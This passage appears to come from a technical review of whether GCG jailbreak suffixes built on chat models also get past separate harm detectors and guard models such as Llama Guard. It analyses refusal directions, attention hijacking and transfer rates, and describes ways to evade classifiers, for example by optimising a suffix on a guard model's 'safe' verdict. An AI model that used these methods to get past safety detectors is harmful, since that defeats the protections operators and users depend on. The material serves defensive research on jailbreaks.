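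The search has gone very well by GCG's measure, because the target string was practically impossible and is now the most likely opening. But the detector's log-odds have fallen by only 0.7. They would have to fall by 4.0 for the detector to pass the prompt at a threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to log-odds of zero.

Whether a request evades the detector depends on the threshold and the request's initial score. An operator who wanted very few false positives might set the threshold at 0.97, and the same small fall would then be enough for the request to pass. A borderline request that started with log-odds of 0.5 (a probability of 0.62) would fall to −0.2 (0.45) and pass even at the lower threshold. Accidental evasion should therefore be most common among requests that the detector only just flags, so a test that uses only blatant requests will tend to find less of it.

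### The request stays in the text

The attack that Zou and colleagues designed leaves the request intact, so a detector on the prompt still receives the words that look harmful.

The attacker can't easily drop the harmful request, because the chat model needs it in order to answer and the target string usually restates it. Adding a suffix that tells the model to ignore the request and do something harmless is an obvious way to lower a detector's score, but it would also make that restatement less likely and so increase the loss *L*.

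The conflict is sharper for a detector that scores the chat model's answer, because a suffix that works better on the model gives the detector more to flag.

There is also evidence that a chat model can stop refusing a request while still representing it as harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal states of three chat models on harmful and harmless requests. The states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful at the last token of the user's instruction, and mainly by whether the model was going to refuse at the last token before the reply. The researchers computed a direction for each distinction by subtracting one group's average state from the other's. In Llama 2, the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles.

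They then tested whether the directions had different effects. They gave the models harmless requests, asked whether each could cause harm, and told the models to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to the internal states switched answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". In prompts with GCG suffixes, the refusal signal had dropped, but the harmfulness signal was still high in some cases. GCG needs to remove the refusal, and it can apparently do so without changing the model's internal assessment of the request. A separate detector has its own internal states, so this result makes it plausible, but not certain, that the detector would still flag the prompt.

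Nor does the presence of the request guarantee a high score. A detector scores the whole text, and added tokens can change how much the original ones count. Take the simple kind of probe that averages a score over all tokens and adds a constant. Suppose a request has 15 tokens that score 6 each, and the constant is −2, which gives log-odds of 4.0. Adding 20 tokens that score zero lowers the average to about 2.6 and the log-odds to about 0.6. The probability of harm falls from 0.98 to 0.64 even though the request hasn't changed. (In a real network the activations on later tokens carry information about earlier ones, so they would rarely be so neutral.)

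That fall has nothing to do with optimisation, because 20 random tokens would have the same effect. To isolate GCG's own effect on a detector, an experiment should therefore compare its suffixes with random ones of the same length. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) uses this control when it measures the effect of a suffix inside a chat model.

### A model of one step

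GCG does not target the detector: each of the 512 swaps it evaluates in a step also has some effect on *D*, but the search ignores this effect. Whether the search tends to help against the detector anyway depends on whether the swaps that help most with the chat model also tend to help with the detector.

Assume that the gains on the two objectives, meaning the falls in *L* and *D*, follow a joint normal distribution across candidates, with correlation *r*. Let *Z* be a candidate's gain on *L*, measured in standard deviations from the average candidate. Its gain on *D* is then

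average gain + σ × (*r* × *Z* + √(1 − *r*²) × *E*)

where σ is the standard deviation of the gains on *D*, and *E* is random noise that is independent of *Z*. Choosing the candidate with the highest *Z* does nothing to *E*, whose average stays at zero. The highest of 512 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.04 on average. The chosen swap therefore shifts the detector's score, relative to an average swap, by about 3.04 × *r* × σ.

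The table gives the result for several correlations, on the assumption that σ is 0.1 and that an average swap leaves *D* unchanged.

| Correlation *r* | Expected change in the detector's log-odds |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | +0.06 |
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.03 |
| 0.5 | −0.15 |
| 1 | −0.30 |

If the correlation is zero, the best swap for the chat model has the same effect on the detector's score, on average, as a random swap. If it is negative, the search makes the prompt easier to detect. This could happen if tokens related to the harmful topic made the restatement in the target more likely, or if the detector's developers had trained it on earlier GCG suffixes. A correlation of 1 is equivalent to ranking the candidates by the detector's own score, so *r* is the fraction of a direct attack's progress that the indirect attack makes without using that score.

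These figures are averages, and single steps would vary a lot. At a correlation of 0.1, the detector's score would still rise in nearly four steps out of ten.

The model is an illustration, and its result cannot simply be multiplied by the number of steps in a run. At a correlation of 0.1, that calculation would predict that 500 steps lower the detector's log-odds by 15, enough to turn near-certain harm into near-certain harmlessness. The same calculation gives an impossible result for the chat model. If the gains on *L* also had a standard deviation of 0.1, 500 steps would lower the loss by 152, but the loss in the earlier example starts at 13.8 and cannot fall below zero. Real gains shrink as the search runs out of good swaps, later swaps overwrite earlier ones, and both *r* and σ change whenever the suffix does. Real candidates are also not independent draws, and the assumption of normality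 is least reliable in the extreme tail, where the winning swap comes from.

### What is known about the correlation

The nearest measurement comes from work on making GCG faster. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (Zhao, Zheng et al., 2024) uses a small "draft" model to discard unpromising candidates before running the full chat model on the rest. At each step, both models score a random sample of the candidates, and the method compares their rankings to decide how far to trust the draft model. With GPT-2 as the draft model and Llama-2-7B-Chat as the target, the agreement averaged 0.45. It also varied considerably between candidate sets, which is another reason not to assume a constant *r* over a run.

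The meaning of 0.45 is not entirely clear. The formula in the paper rescales the usual rank correlation so that 0.5 means no relationship, which would make 0.45 equivalent to a usual correlation of about −0.1. The published code uses the usual correlation, where zero means no relationship and 0.45 is moderate agreement. The code is probably the better guide to what the team ran.

Even on that reading, the comparison made agreement more likely, because both models were computing the probability of the same target string after the same prompt. A chat model and a detector have different outputs, so there is less reason to expect their rankings to match, although this is only a guess about *r* for detectors.

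Older theory leads to a similar expression. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, considered an attacker who changes an input slightly so as to raise one classifier's loss as much as possible, and then submits it to another classifier. If the change is small enough for the loss to behave like a straight line, the second classifier's loss rises by

size of the change × length of the second classifier's gradient × cosine of the angle between the two gradients

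An attacker with direct access to the second classifier would follow that classifier's gradient, so the cosine would be 1. The cosine is therefore the fraction of a direct attack's effect that transfers, and it corresponds to *r* in the model of one GCG step. The length of the classifier's gradient corresponds to σ. If suffix tokens hardly affect a detector's score, the by-product will be small however well the gradients align.

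Demontis and colleagues tested their analysis on classifiers for handwritten digits and Android malware, and found that attacks transferred better between models whose gradients were better aligned. Those models had learned the same task, which makes alignment more likely. That reason to expect alignment is missing here, because predicting the opening of a reply and classifying a prompt are different tasks. The derivation also assumes small, continuous changes to the input, so it doesn't directly apply to token swaps.

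### A guard model's verdict is also a likelihood

The difference in model type may not explain the gap between the objectives. GCG attacks a generative model, which predicts text, while a detector is a discriminative model, which separates classes, but a method for one may still suit the other.

Guard models contradict that explanation, because their verdicts are tokens with probabilities. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) take the classifier's score from the probability of its first token, "safe" or "unsafe". According to *Granite Guardian* (2024), developers often normalise the probabilities of two such tokens with softmax.

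An attacker could therefore load a guard model into GCG in place of the chat model and enter "safe" as the target string. If the two verdict tokens take up practically all of the probability, the likelihood objective for this target is

−log *q*(safe) = log(1 + e^*D*)

This loss rises and falls with *D*, so minimising one minimises the other. For example, when *D* is 4.0, the loss is 4.02. The attack on the guard model uses the same mathematics as an ordinary GCG attack, but it raises the probability of "safe" from the guard model instead of an agreeable opening from the chat model.

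The same holds for detectors with a classification head. Their score is a difference between logits rather than between token probabilities, but an attacker with the weights can still compute its gradient with respect to the suffix.

### Detectors related to the chat model

The case for a low correlation is weakest when the detector and the chat model are closely related. Inan and colleagues built Llama Guard from Llama-2-7B, the same base model that Meta fine-tuned to make Llama-2-7B-Chat, one of the main targets of the original GCG attacks. Such relationships are common. The guard models compared in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) come from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, all of which also include chat models.

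Two models fine-tuned from the same base are likely to share many internal features. If the chat model's refusals and the guard model's verdicts both rely on one of these features, a swap that suppresses it should help the attacker against both models. That would make *r* positive, perhaps substantially. Some features involved in refusal respond strongly to adversarial suffixes.

Llama Guard and a chat model with the same base still perform different computations, because Llama Guard's instruction sets a different task and puts a request for a safety assessment after the suffix, where the chat model would begin its reply. Even two copies of the same network would give different outputs for these two prompts.

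The draft-model experiments also suggest that a shared base model doesn't reliably make two models rank swaps alike. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues tried seven draft models with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Sheared-LLaMA, a cut-down version of Llama 2, had the lowest average agreement, 0.35. The highest, 0.61, came from Flan-T5, which has a different architecture and isn't derived from Llama 2. These draft models were not detectors, so the result can't settle the question for Llama Guard, but it does mean that *r* has to be measured rather than inferred from a shared base.

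### An expectation, not a theorem

Suppose a service used the chat model's probability of refusal as its harm score, calculated by adding up the probabilities of typical refusal openers at the first token of the reply. If a suffix raises the probability of the whole target string to 0.6, the target's first token must have a probability of at least 0.6, which leaves at most 0.4 for all the refusal openers together. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore always pass the prompt, even though GCG never used its score.

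Now suppose that another service's detector cuts off its input before the suffix begins. The suffix cannot change this detector's score, so GCG will never get a flagged request past it. *q* is absent from *L* for both detectors, so its absence cannot by itself prove that suffixes will fail to transfer. It is reasonable to predict that suffixes usually transfer poorly to separate detectors, because the request is unchanged and there is no obvious reason for a high correlation, but this has to be checked against measured detection rates for each detector.

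Poor transfer also doesn't show what would happen if an attacker searched on the detector's own score. Gao tested the HarmBench classifier both with and without guidance from its score, using replies that human annotators had judged harmful and the classifier had correctly flagged. Adding innocuous text around the replies, such as a polite preamble or an opening refusal, changed the verdict on only 3.4% of them. Even when the classifier's own probability guided the choice among ready-made wrappers, the verdict changed in just 1 case out of 15, so the classifier looks robust on this evidence.

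Gao then ran GCG on the detector objective, adding a 20-token suffix and leaving the harmful text unchanged. This changed the verdict in 21 of 30 cases. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 54% to 86%, but even its lower end is far above the results for the wrappers. The search was small, with 50 steps of 32 candidates each, or at most 1,600 evaluations per reply, compared with 256,000 in the standard GCG setup.

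The one-step model suggests why such a small search can work. The best of 32 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing among 32 candidates by the detector's score would therefore move that score further in one step than choosing among 512 by the likelihood objective, unless the correlation between the two objectives were above about 0.68.

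## Why suffixes carry over between chat models

GCG's loss contains no information about detectors or about chat models outside the search, yet its suffixes often work on those chat models. A separate detector may share the weakness behind this if the weakness is common to language models in general, but may not if it is specific to the way chat models refuse.

### Transfer to commercial models in 2023

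Zou and colleagues built three universal suffixes from 25 harmful requests, two optimised on Vicuna alone and one on Vicuna and Guanaco together. They then tested the suffixes with 388 other requests on commercial models whose weights they didn't have. The table gives the attack success rates, where an attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to carry out the request.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
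|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request, plus an instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Ensemble | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

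The ensemble row counts a request as a success if any of the three suffixes, or the joined version, works. An attacker might therefore need four attempts, which would give a detector four chances to flag the attack. The researchers also counted successes generously for PaLM-2, sampling eight replies per prompt and requiring only one to comply.

All five models are now several generations old, but their differences are still informative. Zou and colleagues thought the high success rates on OpenAI's models might be misleading, because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs and is therefore partly a copy of GPT-3.5. Earlier work on images had found that attacks transfer unusually well between a model and its copies. Zou and colleagues suggested testing this explanation by making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4.

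The Vicuna suffixes also worked on nearly a third of the requests to PaLM-2, which Google developed separately, so copying can't be the whole explanation. Zou and colleagues suggest that some transfer may be normal between any language models trained on similar text.

Some suffixes contained recognisable scraps of English, which may also help explain why they carry over. One seemed to be an instruction to repeat the request and put "Sure" next to it. Any chat model trained to follow instructions might act on such a fragment. A detector does not write replies, so it cannot follow an instruction about how to begin one.

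### Overfitting to the source model

A lower loss on the source models did not always mean better transfer. When Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on the Vicuna and Guanaco models, the loss fell steeply in the first half of the run and then levelled off. The success rate on black-box models rose in the first half but fell in the second. They read this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the suffix had begun to rely on details of the source models that other models didn't share.

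The main transfer tests used the lowest-loss suffix from each run, so stopping earlier might have given higher transfer rates. However, an attacker would have to test suffixes on another model to know when to stop.

*Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to the target string. Suppose a suffix already makes a chat model comply, but the model has a 0.9 probability of opening its answer with "To do this, first" and only a 0.05 probability of opening with the target, "Sure, here is". The attack has worked, but the loss on the target is still 3.0, compared with 0.1 for the more likely opening. GCG will keep changing tokens to make the target more likely, and those changes may work only on this model.

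Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this difference in loss the response pattern constraint. They also identify a token tail constraint, which comes from the later tokens of the target. Llama 3, for example, tends to put "Step 1" in bold, while Llama 2 doesn't, so a loss that covers every token penalises a harmful answer for its formatting.

Their "guiding" loss makes two changes. The prompt now includes an explicit instruction to start the response with the target text, so the target is close to what the model would write anyway. The loss then covers only the first few tokens of the target. The researchers also put the adversarial tokens before the request, because two target tokens were enough to guide the search in that position but not when the adversarial tokens came after the request.

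Each string of 100 adversarial tokens was optimised on 20 requests from HarmBench and tested on 200. HarmBench's classifier judged the answers. The table gives the averages of three runs with Llama-3-8B as the source model. The baseline is a slightly improved version of GCG.

| Chat model | GCG baseline | Guiding loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (source) | 31.5% | 85.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.2% | 21.0% |
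| Gemma-7B | 0.3% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 31.5% | 87.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 24.0% | 58.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 17.8% | 88.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 46.8% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4 | 5.8% | 13.5% |
| Average without the source | 18.4% | 50.3% |

With Llama 2 as the source, average transfer rose from 20.5% to 49.9%. Most of the gain came from instructing the model how to begin its response. With Llama 3 as the source, that change alone brought average transfer to 44.8%, while shortening the target alone lowered it to 14.1%. The comparison didn't include the instruction without adversarial tokens, so the instruction itself may account for some of the improvement. In the 2023 tests, a similar instruction had a small effect on OpenAI's models and none on the others.

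Shortening the target increased transfer more for models that were hard to break. With the instruction in place, the transfer rate from Llama 3 to Llama 2 was 21% when the loss covered two target tokens and 2.5% when it covered all of them. The transfer rate to Qwen2 was about 87% in both cases.

Better transfer between chat models could make the attack easier to detect. The added instruction repeats the target text, which restates the harmful request, so a detector checking the prompt receives the harmful content twice. Yang, Zhang and colleagues did not test this, but acknowledge that a perplexity filter, which flags improbable text, could still catch the adversarial tokens.

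### Suffixes and the refusal direction

The guiding loss shows that the usual objective is stricter than necessary, but not what a transferable suffix does inside a model. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2026) investigates this using the refusal direction, here the difference between a chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Adding this direction to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones.

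They measured three properties:

- **Refusal connectivity** is how far the request's activations lie along the refusal direction before the attacker adds a suffix.
- **Suffix push** is how far the suffix moves the activations back along that direction.
- **Orthogonal shift** is how far the suffix moves the activations at right angles to it.

Suppose a request in a simplified two-dimensional space lies 5 units along the refusal direction and 2 units perpendicular to it. Adding a suffix moves it to 1 unit along and 5 units perpendicular. The original request's refusal connectivity is 5, the suffix push is 4 (5 − 1) and the orthogonal shift is 3 (5 − 2).

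Ball and colleagues ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, which gave them 10,000 suffixes for each of four chat models. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, a total of 990,000 attempts per model. Some suffixes failed on their own request but worked on others.

A statistical model of these attempts estimated each property's effect, allowing for some requests being easier to break and some suffixes being stronger than others. Suffix push had the most consistent effect. With the other two properties at their averages, a one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen 2.5, 32 on Vicuna, 37 on Llama 2 and 3 on Llama 3.2. Requests with higher refusal connectivity were harder to break on every model except Llama 3.2, where the effect wasn't statistically significant. Orthogonal shift had a smaller effect, raising the odds of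 success on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 but lowering them on Vicuna and Llama 2.

The similarity between requests mattered little, so a suffix for one cybercrime request need not work best on other cybercrime requests. This makes sense if the suffix mainly affects a general refusal mechanism and not the model's understanding of a topic.

These are correlations, and suffix push is close to the outcome it predicts. A model that is about to comply will have a weak refusal signal just before it replies, whatever the cause. Ball and colleagues therefore added a term to GCG's loss that rewarded suffix push. On Llama 3.2, this raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings, but two other settings lowered it. Suffix push seems to help, but rewarding it gave only a modest gain.

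Most of this evidence concerns transfer between requests on the same model. When Ball and colleagues moved suffixes from Llama 3.2 to Qwen 2.5, which is easier to attack, suffix push still predicted success. Fewer attacks succeeded when they moved suffixes from Qwen to Llama, too few for them to find significant effects.

Separately trained models seem to have related refusal directions. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) mapped one model's refusal direction into the activations of another and removed it from the second model. In all three pairs of models tested, whichever model the direction came from, this raised the attack success rate much as removing the second model's own direction did. With a direction mapped from Mamba to Mistral, the rate was 60%, compared with 27% for a random control. The experiment used no adversarial suffixes, but related refusal directions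 could help explain how one suffix can weaken refusal in two models.

### How suffixes capture attention

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) examines how the suffix influences the model's decision to refuse. Language models use attention to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The chat format inserts a few template tokens between the user's message and the reply to mark the start of the model's turn. Information from the suffix can pass through these tokens or go directly to the reply.

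The team built 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2, a chat model with 2 billion parameters, using a single request for each. When tried on 741 harmful requests, most suffixes worked on more than 2%, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

The researchers then took 1,000 successful attacks and stopped the template tokens from attending to the suffix. Nearly all the attacks failed, even when the researchers forced the reply to begin with "Sure". Blocking the direct route from the suffix to the reply only occasionally made an attack fail. They also copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from successful attacks into failed ones, which made most of the failed attacks succeed. The suffix therefore affects the reply mainly through the template tokens, which the model processes before it writes its first word.

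Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the suffix's influence by splitting the attention output at the last template token into contributions from earlier tokens. A group of tokens has a high dominance score if its contributions account for much of that output. GCG suffixes scored about 1.5 times as high as other added text, including handwritten jailbreak instructions. In the upper layers, the harmful request contributed almost nothing.

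Suffixes with higher dominance also worked on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between dominance and universality was 0.55 at the layer the team measured (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). The relationship remained when the team computed dominance only from attacks that ended in refusal, so it wasn't just a by-product of the attacks succeeding.

The researchers tested this account by both strengthening and weakening attention. Adding a term to GCG's loss that rewarded attention to the suffix raised average universality from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma 2 and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1. On Qwen 2.5, which was already vulnerable, it rose only from 35.1% to 38.6%. As a defence, the researchers scaled down the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's message to the template tokens by a factor of ten. This lowered the success rate of a set of attacks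 from about 60% to between 9% and 24%, depending on the model. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by no more than 2.2 points.

This study is about universality, not transfer between models. The two probably overlap, because a suffix that can override many requests relies less on the details of any one request. But a suffix could capture attention in Gemma 2 using tokens that have no special effect in another model.

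### Losses that suppress refusal

If suffixes work by weakening refusal, an attacker could target refusal directly. An early version of *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* takes this approach. Of 50 suffixes that ordinary GCG found on Llama 2, the best worked on 92% of the harmful requests, even though the search had used only one request. Other suffixes in the set worked on 86% of requests to Mistral and 50% to GPT-3.5 Turbo. These are the best results, not averages, but a suffix that merely forced one target string shouldn't work on so many requests. The researchers inferred that some suffixes switch off a general "safety feature", and they added a term to the loss to do this deliberately. On Llama 3, the success rate rose from 2% with GCG to more than 56%.

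The published version of *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports transfer rates of 90% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 76% on GPT-4o and 48% on o1-preview, an early reasoning model. An early version reported only 22% for GPT-4o, so the transfer rate apparently depends heavily on how the attack is set up. Zhou, Lou and colleagues (2025) also combined GCG with refusal suppression in *Don't Say No* and found that the resulting suffixes transferred to black-box models.

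Suppressing refusal isn't enough by itself. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) dropped the target string and optimised suffixes on Llama 2 solely to reduce the model's activations along the refusal direction. The table compares the version that was most successful by the usual check for refusal phrases with ordinary GCG and with removing the direction from the model itself.

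| Attack | No refusal phrase | Llama Guard: unsafe | HarmBench classifier: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary GCG | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Suffix aimed at the refusal direction | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Refusal direction removed | 98% | 54% | 62% |

The suffix removed refusal wording from 91% of the replies, but the two classifiers flagged few of those replies as harmful. The classifiers probably weren't missing harmful answers, because both flagged more than half of the replies when the researchers removed the refusal direction itself. The search ran for only 200 steps, and ordinary GCG produced no answers classified as harmful, so a longer search might do better.

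### Whether detectors share the weakness

These accounts differ in detail, but in all of them the suffix mainly affects the chat model's decision to refuse. A separate detector makes no such decision. A suffix could therefore transfer between chat models by weakening the refusal direction in each, while leaving the detector's score almost unchanged.

Research on how chat models represent harm supports this inference. *HARC* (2026) finds that the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge in certain layers, most strongly in the late layers of Llama 3.1, and suggests that some jailbreaks exploit this gap. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that GCG suffixes sometimes left the harmfulness signal high, but persuasive rewording sometimes made a chat model represent a harmful request as harmless. This effect of rewording could explain why Karne's indirect wording misled both chat models and detectors.

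The inference is weakest for a probe on the chat model's template tokens, where the suffix has the most influence. A guard model has its own template tokens and attention, but if certain suffix tokens attract attention in language models generally, they could draw the guard model's attention away from the harmful request too. An encoder with a classification head doesn't generate a reply or use a chat template, so these accounts give little reason to expect suffixes to transfer to it.

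Suffixes also transferred unreliably between chat models, even though these models share a task. In tests by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, ordinary GCG suffixes from Llama 3 rarely worked on Llama 2 or Gemma but did much better on models with weak safeguards, such as Qwen2. By analogy, a suffix might get past a detector more because the detector is fragile than because it has anything in common with the chat model.

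None of these experiments measured whether a suffix built for a chat model evades a separate detector. Claude's chat interface seemed to filter some of Zou and colleagues' requests before they reached the model. They thought this might have lowered their success rate but didn't measure its effect, and they expected that attackers could defeat the filter and the model together. Ball and colleagues used a chat model to judge answers. Ben-Tov and colleagues, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, and Cakar and colleagues used classifiers, but only to judge answers. Huang and colleagues' transfer rates are for chat models.

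Yang, Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when HarmBench's classifier labelled the answer harmful. A service that ran the same classifier on its answers, with the same input and threshold, would therefore flag every one of those successes. The 50.3% average success rate is evidence that attacks transfer between chat models, but it includes no attacks that evaded that classifier.

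## Tests of ready-made suffixes against detectors

The most direct test of transfer is to submit suffixes already optimised on a chat model to a detector, unchanged. Some detectors flagged every prompt with a suffix, while others flagged fewer than one in ten. These figures come mostly from side experiments in papers that propose a new detector.

### Llama Guard on 724 optimised prompts

In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) ran two versions of the guard model Llama Guard on 724 harmful requests with optimised suffixes and 16,573 harmless prompts. Llama Guard 1 flagged 85% of the suffix prompts, and Llama Guard 2 flagged 67%. Their precision figures imply that they wrongly flagged only about 1.1% and 0.7% of the harmless prompts, respectively.

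These recalls are an imperfect measure of transfer because the 724 prompts came from three attacks: GCG, AutoDAN and AdvPrompter. AutoDAN writes a suffix one token at a time and rewards readable text as well as the target string. AdvPrompter trains a language model to write suffixes. Alshaalan and Rodrigues don't break the 724 down by attack, but GCG supplied 200 of the 712 prompts from these attacks in their main benchmark, so GCG prompts were probably a minority of the 724 too.

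Some of the GCG suffixes were optimised to lower Llama Guard's own probability of "unsafe", so they weren't ready-made suffixes from a chat model. Alshaalan and Rodrigues note that these prompts lowered the recall. The two versions' recall on the remaining prompts was probably higher than 0.85 and 0.67.

The test also had no baseline. Llama Guard 1 missed 15% of the suffix prompts, but it might have missed some of the same requests without a suffix. In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) ran Llama Guard 1 on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 plainly harmful requests without suffixes, and it missed 13%. Because the requests were different, subtracting one rate from the other wouldn't show the effect of the suffixes. Ordinary misses could account for nearly all of the 15% or almost none of it.

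### No successes in AEGIS

Ghosh and colleagues also tested GCG suffixes on four guard models: the original Llama Guard, a version of it that they had fine-tuned on their own data, NeMo 43B (a general-purpose language model that they instructed to act as a guard), and a fine-tuned version of NeMo 43B. They took 20 suffixes optimised on open chat models, including Llama 2, Vicuna and Gemma, and added them to 10 toxic queries. They counted an attack as failed if the guard model's output contained "unsafe", "Needs Caution" or the name of a harm category.

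| Guard model | Success rate, GCG suffixes | Success rate, TAP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0% | 67% |
| Llama Guard, fine-tuned | 0% | 33% |
| NeMo 43B | 0% | 89% |
| NeMo 43B, fine-tuned | 0% | 0% |

Three of the four guard models were fairly easy to fool with TAP, an attack in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the request. NeMo 43B missed almost nine in ten of the rewritten requests but none of those with GCG suffixes. The result for Llama Guard is also informative because some of the suffixes came from Llama 2, a closely related model.

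The missing baseline matters less in this experiment because if a guard model flags every suffix prompt, the evasion rate is zero however many of the bare requests it would have flagged. The suffixes might still have lowered the guard model's scores without taking them below the threshold. The guard models may also have been reacting to the gibberish and not to the harmful query. Testing the same suffixes on harmless queries would have shown whether they were.

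The sample was small, and its exact size is unclear. If Ghosh and colleagues combined every suffix with every query, they had 200 prompts, and zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.8% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). If they used each suffix once, they had 20 prompts, and the upper limit would be about 17%. They say they used 30 TAP prompts, but no whole number out of 30 gives the 88.88% they report for NeMo 43B, so they may not have counted every attempt.

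In some of the successful attacks, Ghosh and colleagues saw guard models repeat one or two tokens until they reached the length limit, write nonsense, or write nothing, instead of giving a verdict. If a service passes any prompt that the guard model doesn't explicitly flag, an attacker only needs to make the model fail in one of these ways, which may be easier than getting it to classify a request as safe.

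### Sixty prompts with token noise

A more recent result appears to support AEGIS strongly. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a small detector that turns a prompt into 384 numbers and passes them to a conventional classifier. At a threshold of 0.25, the detector flagged all 60 of the paper's "GCG-style" prompts, with an average harm score of 0.79.

The suffixes that Ahmed and colleagues tested were probably not optimised. They call them "GCG-style token noise" and give repeated punctuation and bracketed noise as examples. They don't name a chat model on which they ran a search, or give any search settings. The experiment is better read as a test of random-looking text, and it has no baseline without the noise.

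The same detector flagged none of 60 prompts from DrAttack, which hides a harmful request inside a harmless-looking frame such as a research scenario. The prompts scored 0.05 on average. This fits AEGIS, where rewriting the request worked far better than adding tokens to it.

However, neither result deserves much weight. Ahmed and colleagues report that no harmless test prompt scored above 0.027, but they also report a precision of 95.2% at a threshold of 0.25, which requires some harmless prompts to have scored above 0.25. The two figures can't both be true of the same prompts. The paper also has leftover template text in place of the author biographies.

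### GCG prompts that got past classifiers

Kim, Derakhshan and Harris (2023) provide the main contrary evidence in *Robust Safety Classifier for Large Language Models*, where they concluded that GCG suffixes could bypass existing safety classifiers as well as chat models. They tested OpenAI's Moderation API and the BAD classifier, which Facebook's researchers had trained partly on dialogues in which people tried to provoke unsafe replies. They also tested their own classifier, Adversarial Prompt Shield (APS), a small encoder with 66 million parameters.

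The suffixes came from running GCG separately on individual AdvBench requests, for up to 500 steps, against the chat models Vicuna-7B, Falcon-7B and Guanaco-7B. Each classifier was then placed in front of each chat model. With these suffixes, 83.7% of attacks on Vicuna succeeded despite the BAD classifier, and 84.6% despite the Moderation API.

An attack counted as a success if the classifier passed the prompt and the chat model's reply contained none of 29 stock refusal phrases. A change in the success rate can therefore come from either the classifier or the chat model. With the Moderation API screening prompts, the success rate against Vicuna rose from 3.0% for bare requests to 84.6% with suffixes. Kim, Derakhshan and Harris treat this rise as evidence about the API, but without any classifier the rate rose from 3.1% to 90.8%. The API had blocked almost none of the bare requests, and Vicuna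 itself had refused nearly all of them.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often the API flags GCG prompts that a chat model answers. If Vicuna answers 90.8% of the GCG prompts and 84.6% both get an answer and pass the API, then the API flagged 1 − 84.6/90.8, or about 7%, of the prompts that Vicuna answered. For bare requests and for requests followed by ten random words, the researchers report each classifier's F1 score on all 520 AdvBench requests. All are harmful, so there can be no false positives, and F1 equals 2*R* / (1 + *R*), where *R* is the share flagged. Solving for *R* gives the first two columns below. The last column gives the range across the three chat models.

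| Detector | Request alone | With ten random words | With GCG suffix (answered prompts only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAD classifier | 58% | 9% | 8–15% |
| Moderation API | 7% | 8% | 7% |
| APS, no noise in training | 86% | 64% | 26–42% |
| APS, trained on random words and punctuation | 66% | 65% | 56–68% |

The BAD classifier failed as badly on prompts with random words as on GCG prompts, so an attacker could have defeated it without running a search. The Moderation API missed more than nine in ten requests in every condition, so almost all the GCG prompts it missed were requests it would have missed without the suffix.

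The third row is the best evidence that GCG has an effect beyond that of adding random words. Random words lowered this classifier's detection rate from 86% to 64%, and GCG suffixes lowered it to between 26% and 42%. Optimisation on the chat model might have caused the additional fall, but the suffixes also differed in form. The GCG suffixes were 20 tokens long and usually contained punctuation, while the random ones were ten dictionary words.

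The fourth row suggests that the suffixes' form explains much of the difference. This version of APS was trained on harmful and harmless text followed by 20 random words and punctuation marks, but not on GCG suffixes, and its detection rate hardly changed under attack. If GCG suffixes had exploited some specific weakness that detectors share with chat models, training on random noise would be unlikely to remove it. Training with noise also lowered the detection rate for bare requests from 86% to 66%.

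The last column is less certain than the others because it covers only prompts that a chat model answered, which may not be typical, and because the refusal-phrase check was unreliable. When the researchers checked 100 of Vicuna's replies by hand, they changed 27 labels, 11 from success to failure and 16 from failure to success.

### The comparison that would settle the question
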